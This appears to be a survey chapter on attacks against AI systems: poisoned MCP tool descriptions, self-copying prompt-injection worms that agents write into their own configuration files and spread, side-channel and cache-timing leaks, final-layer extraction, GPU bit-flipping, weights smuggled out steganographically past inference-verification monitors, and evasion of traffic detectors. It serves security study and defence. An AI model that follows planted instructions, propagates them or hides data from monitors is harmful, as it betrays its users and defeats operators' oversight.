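In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent that had access to a genuine connector for the messaging app WhatsApp and to the attacker's own service, which appeared to offer a harmless trivia tool. After the user had approved the trivia tool, the attacker replaced its description with one containing hidden instructions. The agent then used the genuine connector to send the user's message history to the attacker. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, because the agent had legitimate access to the messages.

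*MCPXKIT* (2025) credits Invariant Labs with first describing this change after approval, known as a "rug pull". A code review before installation cannot catch it. The client software could store a cryptographic hash of the approved description and ask the user to approve it again whenever the description changes. That would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it would not stop a description that is malicious from the start.

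*MCPTox* (2025) tested false tool descriptions on a larger scale, alongside tools from 45 real MCP servers. The most vulnerable agent followed the malicious instructions more than 72% of the time. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may resist better.

*MCPSecBench* (2025) reports a 100% success rate on all three client programs it tested, but for an easier goal. The attacker wrote a tool description to match the user's request as closely as possible, and the attack counted as successful if the model chose that tool over the genuine one. All three programs also failed to distinguish a genuine tool from an impostor with the same name. Identifying tools by a verified supplier instead of by name would remove that confusion.

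Asking users to approve tools helps only if the approval screen shows what the model will receive. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines tool descriptions containing characters that are invisible on screen but that a model can still interpret, so the user approves a different text from the one the model receives. Client software can remove these characters or make them visible. The paper also mentions a proposal to generate trusted descriptions independently, so that the supplier no longer writes part of the model's input.

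### Instructions that copy themselves

An attack can spread if a model copies the malicious text into something that another agent will read. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built the first such worm for AI applications and named it Morris II, after the internet worm of 1988. If G is the model, x the attacker's text, and w and y the rest of the input, the text is written so that:

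G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

The symbol ‖ joins pieces of text. The output contains the harmful content and also x itself, ready for the next reader.

In one version of the worm, the victim's email assistant stores the attacker's message in its retrieval database. When the assistant later drafts a reply to someone else, the software retrieves that message, and the model copies the attacker's text into the reply along with private information from other emails. If the recipient has a similar assistant, the cycle repeats. Cohen and colleagues ran the worm only on virtual machines, in an application they had built.

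The revised study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose emails became public. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The recipients' software had to index, retrieve and process the message automatically, but the recipients did not have to click on anything.

Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that looks for outputs resembling the inputs. They report that it caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages. At that rate, 50,000 ordinary messages a day would produce 750 false alarms.

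By 2026, researchers were testing worms on software that people actually use. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands and join group chats. Its behaviour depends on text files that it loads at the start of every session and can also edit. The worm had three steps:

1. An infected agent suggests a change to another agent's setup, and the second agent writes the worm into its own configuration file.
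2. At the next restart, the second agent loads the file and carries out the attacker's command.
3. The file also directs the agent to pass the worm on whenever it posts in a shared chat.

All three steps succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on isolated machines, with up to three attempts per trial. The success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. In all 90 trials of a separate set, the worm was still in the configuration file after five restarts.

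The worm spread further when agents passed it on as a link to a web page or as an add-on package than when they typed it out themselves. Zhang and colleagues followed each chain for up to five infections. Chains averaged 4.8 infections with packages and 4.1 with links, because every victim received the same file. Typed copies averaged only 3.0, because the models reworded the instructions and made them vaguer each time.

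OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the worm completely, but hardly any of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the sandbox switched on.

### Why some outbreaks die out

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied assistants that cannot message each other at all. Their users exchange ordinary files, and each user asks their own assistant to read, write or edit them. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and social groups with 3 to 12 assistants each, planted the attack in one file and ran each simulation twice per model. The results were:

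| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Estimated chance that a chain continues to the next assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 98% |

These differences grow quickly along a chain. At a rate of 71% per step, 18% of chains last five more steps, compared with 90% at a rate of 98%.

The main bottleneck was writing. Once an assistant read an infected file, it adopted the attacker's goal at least 69% of the time, but infected assistants often left the attack out of the next file they wrote. As with a disease, an outbreak grows only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. Roughly, that number is:

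new infections = clean readers × chance that their file carries a copy × chance that a reader adopts it

An outbreak grows when each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. If an assistant's files reach four uninfected assistants, 40% of the files carry a copy of the worm and 70% of the assistants that read a copy adopt it, the average is 1.12 and the outbreak grows. With three readers, the average is 0.84 and the outbreak dies out. Zhang and colleagues projected that a worm would infect most OpenClaw agents even with the most resistant model they tested, but they assumed five contacts per agent in each round. Given the worm's 40% success rate against that model, fewer than 2.5 contacts per round would be too few to sustain an outbreak.

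Real contacts are also uneven. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Resetting an assistant's memory would therefore not end an outbreak, since the next infected file could reinfect it. Scanning the most widely shared files first would probably do more good for the same effort.

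In the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, however, infected assistants sent each new file to a service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. A company that allows its assistants to contact only approved addresses would cut off this service. The attack would then depend on the models' own copying, which loses details at every step, as it did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

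The researchers also tested a provenance check, a classifier that checks whether the instruction in each new memory seems to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. The attack had not been adapted to the classifier, so the perfect detection rate is probably too optimistic.

Warnings may also help. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied goals that agents spread by persuading each other, and found that these goals failed to spread among agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. But a warning alone seems a weak defence against an attacker who knows about it, given how Kimi K2.6 performed against adaptive attacks on its memory.

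These attacks cost more to develop against stronger models. The search for a spreading attack took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. For Grok 4.6, the researchers stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost, when only about a fifth of attacks got past the first assistant. They expect the search would have succeeded with a larger budget, but this is untested. An attacker may not need to design the copying, though. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged on their own during adversarial training, with no effects outside the simulation.

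### Whether these attacks amount to malware

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has developed into a new kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. initial access, when the malicious text enters the model's input
2. privilege escalation, when it overcomes the model's refusal to do something
3. reconnaissance, when the model looks for useful data and tools
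4. persistence in memory or stored documents
5. command and control, when the model fetches new instructions from the attacker
6. lateral movement to other agents, users or applications
7. the harmful action itself

They applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 went through four or more stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026 did. No attack went through more than five.

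This trend shows that longer attacks have become possible on real products, but not that criminals now use them routinely. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and many were demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to make each one more elaborate than the last.

These attacks most resemble malware in how they persist and spread. The OpenClaw worm survived restarts, ran at startup and moved to new hosts, like an ordinary worm. Remote control is much less developed. Only two of the 36 cases kept control through prompts alone. In several others, the injection got the agent to run code, and the attacker then installed conventional malware, which ordinary security tools may detect.

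The term "privilege escalation" fits jailbreaks less well. In ordinary break-ins, it means gaining access that the intruder's account did not have. A jailbreak only makes the model use access it already has, so a company can limit the damage in advance by giving the agent less access.

The order can vary, as with the six stages of Truong-Le and colleagues, and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats every stage as optional. Blocking one stage may therefore not stop the others. When Zhang and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, the worm got into the configuration file in 65% of trials. The model often refused to run the attacker's command after the restart, so that step succeeded in only 48%. But the agent passed the worm on in 55%, so some agents spread it without running the command, and a defender who watched only for suspicious commands would have missed them.

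Brodt and colleagues conclude that defenders need a safeguard for every stage, such as approval for new memories, detection of copied text and limits on which tools the agent can use for each step. These safeguards would do little against a different type of worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), in which an AI agent running on a local model looks for weaknesses in other computers, breaks in and installs a copy of itself. The computers it attacks need not run any AI, so the defence is ordinary network security.

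## Experiments on stealing information through traffic, timing, hardware and answers

An attacker who only wants information can observe the system as it works without changing the model's inputs. Users still get normal answers, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. What the attacker can learn depends on their access, which ranges from seeing encrypted traffic to sharing hardware or controlling the server that runs the model.

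### What encrypted answers reveal

Internet providers, governments and other people on a café's Wi-Fi may be able to watch the size and timing of a user's encrypted packets. These can reveal something about a conversation with a chatbot because encryption leaves the length of the data almost unchanged:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

This would reveal little if the whole answer arrived at once, but most chatbots send each token, or a small group of them, as soon as it is ready. When each packet holds one token, an observer can subtract the constant to get the length of every token. If every word were a token, "money laundering is illegal" would give the lengths 5, 10, 2 and 7.

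Weiss and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to guess the text from such sequences. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of answers and inferred the topic of 53%. The network company Cloudflare responded by adding random-length padding to each token. Some providers already grouped tokens together, which hides their individual lengths.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that an observer can often recognise a conversation's topic without knowing individual token lengths. They asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, sending each of 100 phrasings 100 times. They mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions and recorded only the sizes and times of the encrypted data. They trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations: a set of decision trees, a recurrent neural network and an adapted language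 model. They kept 20 of the phrasings only for the test, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising questions.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if a classifier can find every target conversation without a false alarm. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models and 71% on the most resistant one. Sizes alone were usually enough, but timing alone gave average scores of only about 70%.

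Nearly half of the conversations in this dataset were about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. For 17 models, they projected that a classifier could find 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is much less certain than it sounds because the test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions, too few to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. For several of these models, the share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the targets, and a single false alarm in the test would produce exactly that figure.

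### The providers' fixes

McDonald and Bar Or told the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Others declined or did not reply. The fix at OpenAI and Microsoft adds a field of random length to each piece of the answer. McDonald and Bar Or tested this and two other defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

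| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. Fake packets don't slow the answer, but they typically double or triple the traffic. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current attack methods. This is plausible for an observer who searches everybody's traffic for a rare topic, but less certain for one who follows a single person through many conversations, which they did not test. No independent test of the deployed fixes appears to have been published.

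Padding by a model's host may not protect people using another company's application built on that model. A month before *Whisper Leak*, *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large developers run themselves. In the others, the application may receive padded or grouped tokens from the host but pass them on to the user's browser one by one. When the researchers built such a chatbot on a GPT model, they identified a conversation's topic from a set of ten with 92% accuracy for medical questions and 89% for legal ones. The observer needs access to the same application to collect examples. A company that builds its own mail assistant would have to protect the connection to its staff as well as the one to the host.

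Agents also leave recognisable traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 conversations with ten open models, as well as 2,838 tasks carried out by teams of agents. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and which of six types a request belonged to 76.7% of the time. It also sorted up to 90.7% of the agents' tasks correctly into ten types. These tests used models on the researchers' own servers, so they do not show how well the commercial fixes work. The classifier also had to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a real observer would see traffic that fits none of them.

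### Response times and shared caches

An attacker may be able to learn about another customer's prompt without seeing that customer's traffic. The attacker needs an account with the same host, a cache that both customers share, and a good guess at how the prompt begins.

Many hosts save computing power by keeping the intermediate calculations for recent prompts. If a new prompt starts with the same text, the host reuses them and the first token of the answer arrives sooner. An attacker who suspects that a rival is asking a hosted model about a particular draft contract can send the same contract. An unusually fast reply suggests that someone else has sent it recently.

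Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for caches shared between accounts in September and October 2024. One of their accounts sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. They collected 250 of these times and compared them with 250 times for new prompts. Without a shared cache, the two sets should look alike. They reported sharing only if a difference that large had less than a 1 in 100 million probability of arising by chance.

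Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model. OpenAI's shared cache was for an embedding model. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. The audit is now two years old, so it is weak evidence about today's services.

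Confirming a guess is much easier than discovering an unknown prompt. In principle, an attacker could extend a guess token by token and look for the fastest reply. Gu and colleagues could not do this because they could not reliably detect one extra cached token. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating a measurement may detect the attacker's own earlier request. The timing signal disappeared when the prompt or the matching beginning was short. A long standard form with a few personal details might be easier to attack, since the attacker would already know most of the text.

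Hosts can prevent this by giving each user a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep much of the speed gain, because different users rarely send prompts that begin with the same long passage.

### Recovering a model's final layer

Customers can also learn about the model itself from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), the attackers needed only ordinary paid access to a service that revealed some of the model's scores for possible next tokens.

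A language model first turns the prompt p into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state g(p). The final layer is a table of weights W with l rows and h columns, where l is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives one score, or logit, for every token:

logits = W × g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In one of Meta's LLaMA models, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096. The 32,000 scores therefore cannot vary freely. If h were 2 and l were 3, every possible output would lie on a single plane in three-dimensional space. The attack uses this restriction as follows:

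1. The attacker sends n random prompts, with n larger than h, and writes each list of scores as a column of a matrix Q.
2. Because every column is W times a hidden state, Q = W × H, where H contains the unknown hidden states.
3. The attacker counts how many columns are independent, meaning that no combination of the others produces them. This number stops growing at h, which reveals the width of the model.
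4. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits Q into factors. Two of them multiply to W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

The attacker thus recovers the final layer up to a change of coordinates. Rounding errors make the count in the third step unclear, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in the singular values, which measure how much each new direction contributes. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 or 2,048 values.

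Commercial services did not show all the scores. OpenAI's service showed only the few highest, as log-probabilities, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could raise any token into the visible list, read its value and subtract the bias. Including the same reference token in every query put all the results on a common scale.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete final layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $200 and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed that the method worked. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive.

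Nobody could run a model from this layer alone. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, W contains about 262 million numbers, or 0.4% of the total. Progress on exact extraction seems to have been limited since then. Gu and colleagues used cache timing to infer the general design of OpenAI's embedding model, but not its weights. The review of earlier work in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) still gives the final layer as its example of exact theft from a language model. Brown and colleagues also note that copies made by distillation usually perform much worse than the original. Companies have still attempted distillation on a large scale through false accounts.

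### Changing bits in a graphics card's memory

Attacks on a graphics processor (GPU) require the attacker to run a program on the same card as the victim. Some cloud providers make this possible by giving customers turns on a shared card. An intruder with an ordinary user account on the machine could also run such a program.

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Rapidly accessing one row of cells can drain charge from the next row and flip its bits, an effect called Rowhammer. To prevent this, the chips refresh the rows next to heavily used ones, but attackers can divert these refreshes by accessing decoy rows as well.

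One changed bit can ruin a model because some bits affect a number's value far more than others. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can dominate every calculation that uses it. Flipping the lowest bit of the same weight changes it by only about 0.1%. An attacker therefore needs to flip a bit that does damage, which is easier when more memory cells are vulnerable.

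*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the attack on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory that is also available in the cloud. According to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), *GPUHammer* was the first to flip bits on these cards, and it used the flips to tamper with models' weights and reduce their accuracy. It produced about 16 flips per gigabyte. Later attacks used flips to alter the tables that control access to memory, which gave the attacker administrator rights over the whole machine. With those rights, an attacker could steal data or model weights as well as damage them.

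NVIDIA recommends error correction as the main defence. The card stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which uses 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. This lets the card correct one wrong bit in each group and detect two. If three bits are wrong, it may make a false correction without raising an alarm.

Error correction was enough while bit flips were rare. Lin and colleagues raised the count on the A6000 to about 114,000 per gigabyte by accessing the targeted rows more often. They found between 73,000 and 378,000 on three related cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000. With error correction switched on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after such an error, and Lin and colleagues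 used that delay to gain administrator rights despite the error correction.

They told NVIDIA and the large cloud companies in April 2026. All these attacks concern cards with GDDR6 memory. The largest data-centre processors use another kind of memory, so the attacks do not show that those processors are vulnerable. Owners of the affected cards should still switch on error correction, but they also need to avoid sharing a card with strangers. Some cloud customers cannot switch on error correction, because the provider from which Lin and colleagues rented three of their cards did not offer it.

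### Hiding stolen weights in ordinary answers

Suppose an intruder has taken over a server that runs a secret model. They can read the weights, but the company blocks all outgoing traffic except answers to customers. The intruder can still send the weights out by hiding them in those answers, a technique called steganography.

For example, if the model scores "begin" and "start" equally, the intruder's program can choose "begin" to send a 0 and "start" to send a 1. An accomplice with a customer account collects and decodes the answers. The text reads normally, so a filter that looks for strange output would probably miss the hidden message.

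The main obstacle is the size of the model. Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days as:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, or 28.8 trillion bits. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts, each of which receives ten pages of text a day (240,000 bits), and can use 10% of the output. This gives:

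- leak per day: 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits, or 600 megabytes
- time without compression: 28.8 trillion ÷ 4.8 billion = 6,000 days, or more than 16 years
- time with the weights compressed to 1/32 of their size: about 188 days

If the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing from 0.25% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes less than four days with compression.

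These figures favour the attacker. Controlling 200,000 active accounts unnoticed would be difficult, and compressing a model to 1/32 of its size would probably damage it. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter and then repaired it with further training. Its score on a standard multiple-choice exam fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, slightly milder than 1/32, the score fell to 48.4%. They suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters could be compressed to 1/160 of its size, but they based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether the model still worked.

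Brown and colleagues also tried marking the weights so that a company could trace a stolen copy. The mark recorded when and where the copy was stored, and it survived ordinary fine-tuning. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

### Checking answers by repeating them

A company can limit the leak by checking whether its servers choose the expected tokens. Models normally pick tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. A second computer with the same model, seed and preceding text should therefore pick the same token. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a separate server checks a secret random sample of answers this way. It can check every position in an answer in a single pass, which takes much less computing power than writing the answer.

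Honest servers do not always produce the same output from the same input, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Intruders can therefore hide data only in token changes that a rounding error could explain. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for a model with 30 billion parameters, this limits the leak to less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a system that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

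This limit assumes that the checking server and its logs are secure, and that the intruder has no other way to send data, such as varying the timing of the answers. An intruder skilled enough to take over the main server might also reach the checking server.

Deciding when to raise an alarm is also difficult. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied the earlier rules for judging single tokens to streams of 250 answers from four models. Against an intruder who did not know the seed, an alarm triggered by a single "dangerous" token missed every attack and went off in every harmless stream. It missed the attacks because the intruder always chose highly ranked tokens, which the rules classed only as suspicious. It gave false alarms because rounding errors sometimes produced a lower-ranked token.

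Their own monitor combines evidence from many answers. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each answer by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Honest answers do not raise the score on average, so if all the answers are honest, the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching the alarm level of 200. Allowing for errors in q, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to estimate q.

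The monitor caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can better avoid detection by changing tokens only in near-ties. The monitor caught such an attack at 0.026 bits per token on one model, but on another it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token across all 250 answers.

The 200,000 accounts in the example above receive roughly 1.3 billion tokens a day, so at 0.03 bits per token, stealing even the compressed model would take about 60 years. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method cannot prevent the theft of such small secrets, so a company that uses it should also keep passwords and keys off the servers that write the answers.

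## Tests against AI that runs communication networks

Network operators use AI mainly to spot malicious traffic and to decide how to use radio equipment and capacity. An intrusion detector classifies each flow (a series of packets between two computers) as normal or malicious. Encryption hides the contents of most packets, so many detectors use only their sizes and timing. In the O-RAN mobile networks described earlier, third-party programs are called xApps on the faster controller and rApps on the slower one. These programs recognise radio interference, steer phones between cells and switch off cells to save power. Some now use language models. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* describes an xApp in which GPT-4 divides up radio capacity.

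### How an evasion attack works

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and changes its input. Suppose a detector turns a flow into a list of numbers x, such as packet counts and delays, and raises an alarm if the score s(x) is above a threshold t. The inputs that score exactly t form the decision boundary. Starting from a malicious flow, the attacker looks for a change δ such that:

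s(x + δ) ≤ t, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change the attacker can make. An attacker who knows the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each number. The fast gradient sign method moves every number by ε in whichever direction lowers the score.

Altering an input to fool a detector is harder with network traffic than with a photograph, where the attacker can adjust any pixel. Packets have a maximum length, and a flow's statistics depend on each other, since the total size must equal the number of packets times their average size. The attack also has to keep working, and a flood of requests that slows down enough to look normal no longer overwhelms its target. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) therefore distinguishes attacks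 that edit the table of numbers given to the detector from those that produce traffic someone could actually send.

A made-up example shows how timing and padding can help an intruder. A detector divides time into one-second windows and gives each window a score:

score = 0.1 × number of packets + 0.5 × share of packets under 100 bytes

It raises an alarm above 0.8. An infected device sends eight 60-byte packets, one every 0.05 seconds, from 10.60 to 10.95 seconds.

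- Without changes, the score is 0.1 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, which raises an alarm.
- If the intruder delays the last four packets by 0.2 seconds, they fall into the next window. Each window now scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, which is still too high.
- If the intruder also pads two of the four packets in each window to 400 bytes, each window scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and there is no alarm.

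All eight messages still arrive, at most 0.2 seconds late.

### Altered tables and altered packets

Editing the table is much easier for researchers. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the numbers for each malicious flow towards those of the average harmless flow. At full strength, this edit gives every attack the same adjustable numbers, whatever its purpose. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker may be unable to produce such traffic.

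In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) measured this problem on recorded industrial traffic. They ran two attacks that edited the table, one that made random changes and one that queried the detector after each change. In roughly 44% to 67% of windows, the edited numbers were arithmetically impossible. The querying attack needed up to 328,870 queries for one type of malicious traffic, a number that a defender could easily notice.

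Their own attack makes no queries. Like the delay in the example, it shifts packets just far enough to cross the nearest window boundary. After these shifts, a neural network missed 96% of the windows it had previously detected for slow attacks that tie up a server's connections. For ransomware traffic, it missed 41%, while two detectors based on decision trees missed about 6%. All three detectors missed less than 2% for port scanning, password guessing and denial-of-service traffic in one of the two datasets. Some of the missed windows had lost all their packets, which left the detector nothing to classify.

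Larger shifts move more packets but are easier to spot. A clock-drift monitor missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, but 34% when the limit was one second.

The most thorough test with real packets is by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. Their attack, NetMasquerade, learns as follows:

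1. A neural network trains on more than a million ordinary flows until it can fill in missing packet sizes and delays.
2. A second program makes up to ten changes to a malicious flow, either altering a packet or inserting one, and the first network supplies realistic values.
3. The attacker sends a harmless flow with the same sizes and timing to a computer behind the detector. A reply means that the flow got through.
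4. The second program learns from the result which changes to make.

Liu and colleagues tested six detectors on recordings of 12 kinds of malicious traffic. Before the attack, they measured performance by the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. For comparison, they also tried random changes. The averages were:

| Detector | F1 score before | Missed after random delays | Missed after random delays and extra packets | Missed after NetMasquerade |
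|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.96 | 11% | 52% | 99% |
| FlowLens | 0.97 | 18% | 53% | 97% |
| NetBeacon | 0.98 | 19% | 39% | 98% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.95 | 13% | 45% | 98% |
| CICFlowMeter with a neural network | 0.99 | 22% | 50% | 96% |
| Kitsune | 0.93 | 12% | 42% | 92% |

The attack needed few probes. Against NetBeacon, it reached 70% of its final success rate after 500 probes and 89% after 1,000. Its changes barely affected the data rate of two flooding attacks, so the floods should still have worked.

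However, Liu and colleagues attacked detectors they had set up themselves. Their method also relies on the detector dropping suspicious packets. If the detector only alerted staff, every probe would get through and the attacker would learn nothing from the replies.

A defence called BARS guarantees that small changes to a detector's input numbers will not alter its classification. It failed against NetMasquerade because inserting even a few packets can change those numbers by more than the guarantee covers. Liu and colleagues suggest training detectors on altered packets or varying the model at random, but did not test either.

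*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) reports more success with a separate detector for disguised traffic, which caught most of it and left the original detector unchanged. But if either detector can raise an alarm, the combined system keeps all the original's false alarms and may add more. That could be a problem on a busy network, for the same reason as in the mail example.

### Whether real attackers would bother

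Apruzzese and colleagues, who wrote *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, worked with industry and could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and that simple blind changes are far easier to make. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics carried out some of the supposed real-world cases without malice, which makes those cases weak evidence of a threat.

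Newer experiments show that attackers don't need the detector's gradients. An attacker using NetMasquerade needs to know only whether a flow got through, and one using the attack by Ennaji and colleagues doesn't need even that. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers could also try random changes and keep whichever works best. A company therefore shouldn't rely on keeping its detector secret.

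These experiments show what attackers could do, but Apruzzese and colleagues were describing how real attackers behave. Liu and colleagues' results even support the view that simple methods are often enough. Random delays and extra packets hid 39% to 53% of malicious flows with no training or probing, which may satisfy an intruder who needs only one connection to get through. However, successful evasion raises no alarm, so investigators would probably miss many cases.

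### Misleading the programs that control a mobile network

xApps in an O-RAN network share a database of measurements, so an attacker may be able to change the model's input directly. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), Chiejina, Kim and colleagues built a small working network with real radio signals and installed a malicious xApp that altered measurements before a jamming-detection xApp could read them.

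Small changes to the jamming detector's input reduced its accuracy from 98% to 0% when it used images of the radio spectrum, and from 97.9% to 3.7% when it used four statistics such as throughput and signal quality. When the researchers switched on a jammer, the network failed to adapt, so throughput fell and transmission errors rose. Defensive distillation, which trains a replacement model on the original's softened confidence scores, restored accuracy to 96% with images and 98.3% with statistics.

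This attacker knew the victim's model, but the one in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) did not. Instead, a malicious app observed the victim's inputs and decisions and used them to train a copy. The main difficulty was speed. With one large copy, calculating how to alter a single spectrum image took four seconds, but the controller works in under a second, so 87.5% of the images would have gone through unaltered. The researchers therefore calculated in advance one change that worked on most images. In the live test, the xApp missed the jamming, and the network again had more errors and lower throughput.

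They also attacked an rApp that switches off cells when demand is low. In tests on data from a real city's network, attacks using their best copy led the rApp to the attacker's chosen decision in 69% of cases and to some wrong decision in 90%. In an emulated network, the attack switched off two of six capacity cells at a busy time. Users of those cells moved to a cell already serving others, and download throughput dropped suddenly. Defensive distillation and adversarial training made the attacks harder, but larger changes to the input data overcame both.

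The malicious app needs write access to the shared data. O-RAN's rules require certificates, signed software and access controls, but Gajjar and colleagues warn that dormant malicious code can pass the initial checks and that operators may grant write access to apps that only need to read. Least privilege, giving each program only the access its task requires, would prevent such apps from changing the measurements they read.

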